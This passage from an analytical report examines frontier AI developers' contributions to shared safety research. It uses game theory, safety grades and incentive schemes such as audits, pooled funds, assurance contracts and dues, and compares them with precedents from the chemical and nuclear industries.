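- Anthropic usually gives approved researchers about $1,000 in credits for using its models, and OpenAI gives up to $1,000.

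The Institute found no dedicated grant programme for outside safety research at Meta, xAI or Mistral, or at the three Chinese developers.

A much larger sum may come from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In March 2026 it promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year, with AI resilience as a core focus. Its plans include independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research. If 2% of the $1 billion went to shared safety research, that would be $20 million, more than the entire AI Safety Fund. But the Foundation also funds health research, and it did not specify a share for safety in its answer to the Institute's survey.

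OpenAI's $7.5 million gift is more than half the size of the $12 million fund, which had eight named supporters. A developer that gives in its own name can expect more credit and more influence over the research topics than it would get by contributing an unspecified share of a pooled fund. This pattern is consistent with the private benefits described earlier as joint production, but it could also just reflect the convenience of acting alone.

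### Grades for safety practice

The Future of Life Institute publishes the best-known comparison of developers. For the Summer 2026 edition, it gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators for nine companies. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in the areas they knew about, and the Institute averaged the grades.

| Developer | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Grade for existential safety |
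|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

These grades mostly concern how safely a company builds and runs its own models. The indicators include tests for dangerous capabilities, protection of users' privacy, military use and rules for whistleblowers. Only two of the 37 indicators, published safety research and support for outside researchers, directly measure contributions to research that others can use. Both belong to the existential safety category, which covers preparation for extreme risks from future AI. The experts could give these two any weight they liked.

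Meta illustrates the difference. It rose from sixth place in the previous edition to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The Institute credits Meta with a more detailed safety framework and with paying outsiders who report flaws related to catastrophic risks. Both changes improve how Meta manages its own models, and both could have happened without any increase in shared research. Meta also published three qualifying papers in the first five months of 2026, compared with one in all of 2025, but it still received an F for existential safety, the same grade as companies with no papers.

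### Testing the predictions

The earlier models predict which kinds of developer will contribute least. The table compares each prediction with the Institute's count of papers since 2023. Of the measures here, that count covers the most developers and comes closest to measuring shared safety research. Most of the traits in these predictions have no direct measure, so the second column gives rough substitutes.

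| Who should contribute least | Rough measure of the trait | Developers that fit | Developers that do not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with contributions of zero | None needed | xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba |
| Developers with a smaller stake | Size of the whole company | DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral are small and have no papers | Meta and Alibaba are large but have few papers; Anthropic has more than Google |
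| Poorer developers | Compute at the end of 2025, for five developers | xAI is last on both measures and Meta is fourth | OpenAI has the most compute but is third in papers; Anthropic is third in compute but first in papers |
| Developers with a lower private benefit | Reliance on a reputation for safety | Anthropic relies on it heavily and publishes most | OpenAI faces lawsuits over harm to users but publishes less than Anthropic |
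| Developers that trail in the race | Strength of their best models | DeepSeek and Mistral trail; Anthropic was ahead in mid-2026 | OpenAI led in 2023 but published less than Anthropic or Google DeepMind |
| Less visible developers | The Institute's grade for sharing information | All nine, allowing for ties | None |
| Developers that doubt the risk | Leaders' public statements | Mistral's leaders play down the risk; Anthropic's emphasize it | xAI, whose founder has warned about AI for years |

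The prediction that every developer contributes nothing is false for five of the nine developers. The other four have counts of zero, though the count could have missed their contributions. A single published paper from any developer is enough to refute this prediction, but not the others in the table, which concern who contributes less and allow for exceptions.

The stake row depends on how one measures what a company could lose. According to the Future of Life Institute, SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 at a valuation of about $250 billion, so xAI's owners have a great deal to lose despite its lack of papers. But what matters in the theory is the loss a company expects from the particular disasters that safety research could prevent, which isn't necessarily larger for a larger company.

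The rank test that Olson and Zeckhauser applied to NATO can be repeated on the five developers in Epoch AI's estimates, with compute as the measure of wealth. The order by compute is OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The order by papers is Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. The rank correlation is 0.6, similar to the NATO figure for 1960. But the NATO test covered fourteen allies. With only five developers, a random ordering would produce a correlation at least this high about one time in six.

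Ranking developers by papers per unit of compute gives the same order. Anthropic has 3.9 papers per 100,000 H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 2.5, OpenAI 1.6, Meta 0.9 and xAI none. Among the three leaders, those with more compute contribute less in proportion to it, contrary to Olson's idea that the largest members contribute more than their share. The comparison is crude because the papers go back to 2023 and the compute figures are for the end of 2025. Paper counts are also a poor measure of contribution, since one widely used method may be worth more than twenty minor results.

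The private-benefit row is the weakest because no developer has reported what it gains from publishing a safety paper, and an outsider can easily explain any result afterwards. One might argue that Anthropic publishes a lot because its reputation depends on safety, and that OpenAI publishes less because safer products reduce its legal risk while shared research does not. Both explanations are plausible, but it would be just as easy to explain the opposite result.

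A leading developer with a great deal at stake and a close rival seemed the most useful case for separating free-riding from the race to lead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all fit that description, and they publish the most safety research. The race has clearly not stopped them from sharing, which counts against a simple version of the race explanation.

The race seems to have had more effect on their promises to slow down. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic's 2026 policy makes delay depend on whether the company believes it has a significant lead. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One would expect both conditions from a company that fears being overtaken,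 but neither involves withholding research. Stopping training for six months may be a much greater sacrifice for a developer than publishing a paper.

Cause and effect are hard to separate in the belief row. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who run the two companies, urged caution because safety measures were lagging. Both companies publish safety research, as the theory would predict if their leaders are worried. But a company with many safety researchers also learns more about the dangers and has staff who press its leaders to speak about them. Chief executives' statements are also an uncertain guide to what their companies believe when they set budgets.

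Several rows also identify the same developers. DeepSeek and Mistral are smaller than Google, behind in the race and less open about their practices, so their lack of papers appears to support three predictions at once. Separating these traits would require comparing developers that differ in one trait but are similar in the others. Nine companies allow very few such comparisons, and the companies in those few also differ in other ways, such as whether Chinese or American law applies to them.

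### What the visible part leaves out

Visibility fits the data better than any other trait. Anthropic has the highest grade for sharing information, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta comes next, and the other five have grades of D or D-. No developer has more papers than one with a better grade. However, a secretive developer would probably have a low grade and few papers even if it did a great deal of safety research, so this pattern does not confirm that hidden contributors give less.

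This is a selection problem. Outsiders see only the research that developers choose to release, so they cannot treat it as a fair sample of what developers do. A short list of papers might result from low effort, secrecy or a focus on topics that the count excludes. Three imaginary developers show how different these cases can be:

| Developer | Safety studies completed | Studies released | Released studies that fit the count's definition |
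|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Secretive | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Different research mix | 50 | 50 | 10 |

Three developers could each score 10 on a count of shared safety papers. The first two have shared the same amount of research, so the count compares them fairly, but it doesn't show why they contribute so little. The first needs an incentive to do more research, while the second needs an incentive to release research it has already done. The third has shared five times as much as either of them, mostly on subjects such as reliability that the count leaves out.

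There is some evidence of secrecy. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* reports that safety researchers at Google DeepMind seem to have found it harder to get resources or permission to publish, though this comes from the author's acquaintances and may not be typical. If it is right, Google DeepMind's drop from 13 papers in 2023 to 9 in 2025 could reflect both less research and less freedom to publish it.

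Developers can also contribute in ways that the public cannot see. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Outsiders cannot tell a member that has passed on dozens of useful warnings from one that has only received them. Counting public papers would miss these warnings, although they might matter more to the other members than another paper would.

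Because developers choose what to publish, their published work may not show how they divide their effort among kinds of research. If they keep private the methods that help sell their products and publish those that only prevent rare disasters, their published work will overstate how much of their effort goes to preventing rare disasters. It could also understate that effort, because a developer might withhold findings that make its own models look dangerous.

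The Future of Life Institute acknowledges a similar problem with its grades, which rely mainly on public information. It has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice, and it has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful. Four of the nine companies did not return its survey. One of them, xAI, had returned it for every earlier edition, so its lower rank could partly reflect the missing information.

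Figures for staff time and compute spent on safety research would distinguish the low-effort developer from the secretive one if every developer used the same definitions. A list of completed studies, noting which ones the developer released and why it withheld the others, would show how much secrecy mattered. Someone outside the company would have to check the list, because a developer could withhold a merely valuable finding by claiming it was too dangerous to publish. To identify the third developer, researchers would need to apply one classification to every developer's releases, in Chinese as well as English.

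None of this would show how useful the research was to others. The best evidence of that would be which methods, tools and test questions rivals adopted, and how much it would have cost them to produce their own. A developer with ten papers that every competitor uses may have contributed more than one with forty that nobody has tried to apply.

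## Audits, pooled funds and other ways to make contributions visible or binding

To raise contributions, a scheme has to change some part of the game, such as how likely others are to detect a developer that holds back, the private return from contributing, the penalty for contributing little, or which players share the benefit. Most schemes that governments and AI companies have set up or proposed so far concern how safely a developer runs its own models, and they do much less to change what it contributes to shared research.

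### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, US President Donald Trump and executives of Nvidia and five developers (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump had adopted "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of controls and audits that each company should have:

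1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team that checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved.

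The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties and creates no legal requirements. It leaves open the possibility that the four layers will become law later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

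The accord makes it more likely that someone will detect poor safety work on a company's own models. But the auditor reports to the company's board, and Gan notes that the companies do not have to publish the results. Rivals may therefore learn nothing they could use to reward or punish one another. None of the four layers measures what a company gives to research that others can use, so a company that published nothing and paid into no fund could pass every audit. Auditors could also use the same records to count the safety studies a company had completed and released, but the accord does not require this.

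The accord also lets each company decide how much compute to use for capability research. In Gan's model of the race, each developer therefore gains as much as before from speeding up, and the race does not slow down.

If every developer in the model published its capability findings immediately, they would all slow to the pace that a common rule would set. None could get ahead, and each developer would bear all the danger its research added, because that research would also advance the others' AI models. Gan cautions that real releases come late, leave things out and also reach foreign rivals. Revealing how much compute goes to safety would not have the same effect, because it makes no findings public.

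### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body to set safety standards for frontier models. They hope to launch it, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It had apparently not launched by early December 2026. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that the body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and is modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. US law requires most brokerage firms to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them. The three companies have not said what powers the new body would have.

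李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* gives a fuller account of the plans, in Chinese. The body would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents and certify auditors. These measures would make it easier to detect careless work by developers on their own models. The body would also specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and this could apply to shared research too. For example, such a body could have defined what counted toward OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its compute to alignment and checked whether the company delivered it.

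The standards body's founders have not decided who will belong. They do not expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or many developers of open models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. If meeting the standards costs the companies that write them little and smaller competitors a lot, the body could help those companies compete for market leadership as well as promote safety.

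The body's work could become a form of shared safety research. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed the idea in July 2026. He wanted the body to have enough staff and compute for large-scale testing, with industry probably providing most of the money. Developers that did not pay could still use any test methods it published, so it would need a rule about who pays what.

Competition law limits what rivals can agree on. OpenAI's policy chief said in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google needed no antitrust waiver to work together on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Two senators nevertheless proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies exchange information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Protecting these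 exchanges is much less than letting companies agree to pay for research or to punish those that don't.

Gan points out that US authorities judge joint research ventures and standard-setting case by case, weighing benefits against harms. A pooled research fund would probably be easier to defend than an agreement to release fewer products.

### Warnings for members only

The information-sharing agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum changes the set of players. The Forum's *Publications* page lists the announcement of the agreement on 28 March 2025, a progress update on 16 February 2026, and a brief on information sharing and incident reporting in May 2026. Because the warnings shared under the agreement are a club good, the members can in principle expel a member that contributes nothing.

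Expulsion is a better threat than a general refusal to contribute. In the example with four players, 20 units each and m = 0.4, each player ends a round with 32 units if everyone gives everything. If one player holds back and the others respond by giving nothing, all four end with 20. If the others expel that player and keep contributing, the free-rider still ends with 20, but they get 24 each. Expulsion hurts the free-rider just as much and leaves the others better off, so the threat is more credible.

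However, members may not know whom to expel, because they can see which warnings a member sent but not which it withheld. A developer that found no serious vulnerabilities all year looks the same as one that found ten and reported none.

### Pledges that depend on other pledges

An assurance contract is a promise to contribute that binds only if enough others make the same promise. In the same example, suppose each player can sign a contract to give all 20 units. The table shows what a player earns under two versions of the contract, assuming a player who does not sign gives nothing.

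| How many of the other three sign | Contract needs four: sign / refuse | Contract needs three: sign / refuse |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 |
| Two | 20 / 20 | 24 / 20 |
| Three | 32 / 20 | 32 / 44 |

When the contract takes effect only if all four players sign, signing never lowers a player's payoff and raises it by 12 if the other three sign. In the ordinary game, a player loses 0.6 for each unit contributed, whatever the others do. The requirement that all four sign removes that loss because a player who refuses also loses the other three players' contributions.

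This version's weakness is that any player can block it. If one developer refuses to sign because it thinks the risk is imaginary, the group ends up with nothing. Lowering the threshold to three solves that problem but gives each player a reason to hope the other three will sign. Three may well sign, but the model cannot predict which one will stay out.

When stakes are unequal, the game suggests that the likely free-rider is the developer whose contribution the others can most easily do without. When developers A, B and C had stakes of 6, 3 and 1, A alone paid for 6 units of research. Suppose a contract commits them to the compromise described earlier, in which A pays 8.4, B pays 1.2 and C pays 0.4, and all three gain. If the contract needs only A and B, C does better by staying out, because it then gets 9.6 units free. Its net benefit is 2.26 outside the contract and 1.90 inside it. A and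 B still gain without C, so they have little reason to insist that it sign.

Nobody signing can also be an equilibrium, because a player who expects the others to refuse gains nothing by signing. To solve this, the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed that an organizer pay the signers if the contract fails and charge them a fee if it succeeds. With a payment of 1 and a fee of 2 in the four-player version, a signer gets 21 instead of 20 if someone else refuses, and 30 instead of 20 if everyone else signs. Signing is then a dominant strategy. A foundation or government starting a research fund could be the organizer.

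All of this assumes that those who sign also pay. If a signer can secretly keep its 20 units once the contract binds, it ends with 44 instead of 32, so the players have the same incentive to free-ride as in the original game. When contributions are in money, an independent agent can prevent this by holding the deposits and returning them if the total falls short. The agent does not need to reveal who paid what. If the project goes ahead only when the account holds all 80 units, anyone who withholds part of their share stops it. This does not work for promises of staff time or research effort, because nobody can count them reliably. An assurance contract therefore suits a pooled fund much better than a joint promise to "do more safety research".

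### Dues and minimum shares

Compulsory dues add a penalty for not paying. The chip consortium SEMATECH charged its members 1% of their semiconductor sales, and AI developers could fund shared safety research similarly. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. A 0.1% levy on that spending would raise $50 million from one company, about four times the size of the AI Safety Fund. An auditor can confirm such a payment from bank records, so even a modest fine for non-payment should be enough to get companies to pay.

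Dues may change who pays without raising the total. If a rule made B pay 2 units and C pay 1, A would cut its contribution from 6 to 3, and the total would stay at 6. The rule would be fairer by the benefit-share benchmark but would produce no more research. To reach the efficient total of 10, the rule would also have to bind A, for example by making all three pay their benefit shares of 6, 3 and 1. A developer's size may also be a poor guide to its stake, which would be a problem for a levy on revenue or compute.

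A minimum safety share of compute is different because a developer could meet it entirely with work on its own models. In Gan's model, raising every developer's safety share from 5% to 10% lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75% to 67.5%. Developers cancel part of the benefit by speeding up, as with the 25% share described earlier.

Such a rule would also depend on developers' own descriptions of what counts as safety research. One remedy would be to make them give part of the required compute to outside researchers. The recipients could confirm how much they received and would have less reason than the developer to keep the results secret.

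### When a weak rule makes things worse

A rule that covers only some contributors can lead the others to do less. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study a developer that makes a general-purpose model and a specialist company that adapts it for uses such as medicine. The developer sets the model's initial level of safety, and the specialist can then raise it. They share the revenue, which rises with the final level of safety, and each pays for its own work.

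Suppose two companies split a product's revenue equally, each unit of safety adds 1 to that revenue, and each company's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 and each company earns about 0.19 after costs.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below what it would have reached anyway. The developer can stop all its safety work, because it knows the specialist will have to supply the whole 0.49. The specialist does so because it still makes a profit of about 0.005. The developer's profit rises to about 0.25, and the product is slightly less safe than it would have been without the rule.

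Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the model, some weak rule backfires whenever both companies get part of the revenue. But minimum safety levels for both can help. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the finished product has to reach 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than it did without regulation. The companies could not rely on an unenforced promise to do this, because once the developer had reached 0.5, the specialist would do best to add only its usual 0.25, leaving the developer with about 0.13.

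The model describes a developer and its customer, not rival developers that share research. It still gives a reason to worry about regulating only the companies that build products on frontier models, since the developer can then put less effort into safety.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry offers evidence on what happens when companies promise to behave well but face no penalties. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme all its members had to adopt. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The programme had ten principles and more than 100 management practices but set no pollution targets. Each company assessed its own progress every year and reported it to the association.

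In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox examined which companies joined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, and whether it helped. They used official records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, weighting chemicals by toxicity and adjusting for each plant's size and industry. To measure how well known the companies were, they asked business students which names and brands they recognized.

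Larger and better-known companies were more likely to belong to the programme, as were those that mainly made chemicals. This fits Olson's prediction, because such companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But members also tended to pollute more than similar non-members. Heavier polluters may have wanted the help or the protection of a respectable label. Membership was therefore a poor sign of good performance, and the same caution applies to AI. xAI signed the White House accord, although the Future of Life Institute counted no safety papers from it.

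Members did not improve faster than other companies. In some estimates they improved more slowly, but that difference was not significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. After 1990, non-members began cutting emissions faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. This may be because the programme drew critics' attention to non-members. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. The study did not measure other goals of the programme, such as preventing accidents.

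King and Lenox attributed the disappointing results to the lack of explicit sanctions, and noted that antitrust rules often limit the penalties an industry can impose on its own members. They suggested that informed outsiders might have to check and punish members instead. The programme later required outside certification, starting in 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically detectable average effect of certification. This result is discouraging for the accord's outside audits, which also come without penalties.

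### The nuclear operators

American nuclear plant operators had more success. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. It evaluates every plant every two years, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, attributes its influence partly to numerical grades, confidential reports, pressure from other operators and the effect on insurance rates. The commentator Jack Devanney says it would be almost impossible to insure a plant outside INPO.

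INPO therefore changes several parts of the game. Inspections make poor work easier to detect, cheaper insurance gives each operator a private return, and poor performers face individual penalties. A federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can also shut a plant down. King and Lenox report that INPO twice passed its assessments to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

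US reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after the accident and more than 90% of the time by 2010, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Running time measures reliability more than safety, and other things besides INPO also changed in those years. But INPO's private reviews show that a scheme can work without publishing contributions, though the people who can apply pressure must see them. At INPO, those people include the chief executives of the other operators.

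Nuclear operators also help one another directly. An engineering manager from Exelon spent a week at a plant belonging to its competitor Entergy, with the full support of Exelon's management. AI developers have more reason to hesitate, because a developer that helps a rival may lose customers to it, whereas regulation reduced competition between nuclear operators. Nuclear operators also had a regulator that could act on what the inspectors found. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California came closer to that arrangement in November 2026, with proposals that include independent monitors inside AI companies. If such monitors had access to research records, they could also see which safety findings a company was withholding.
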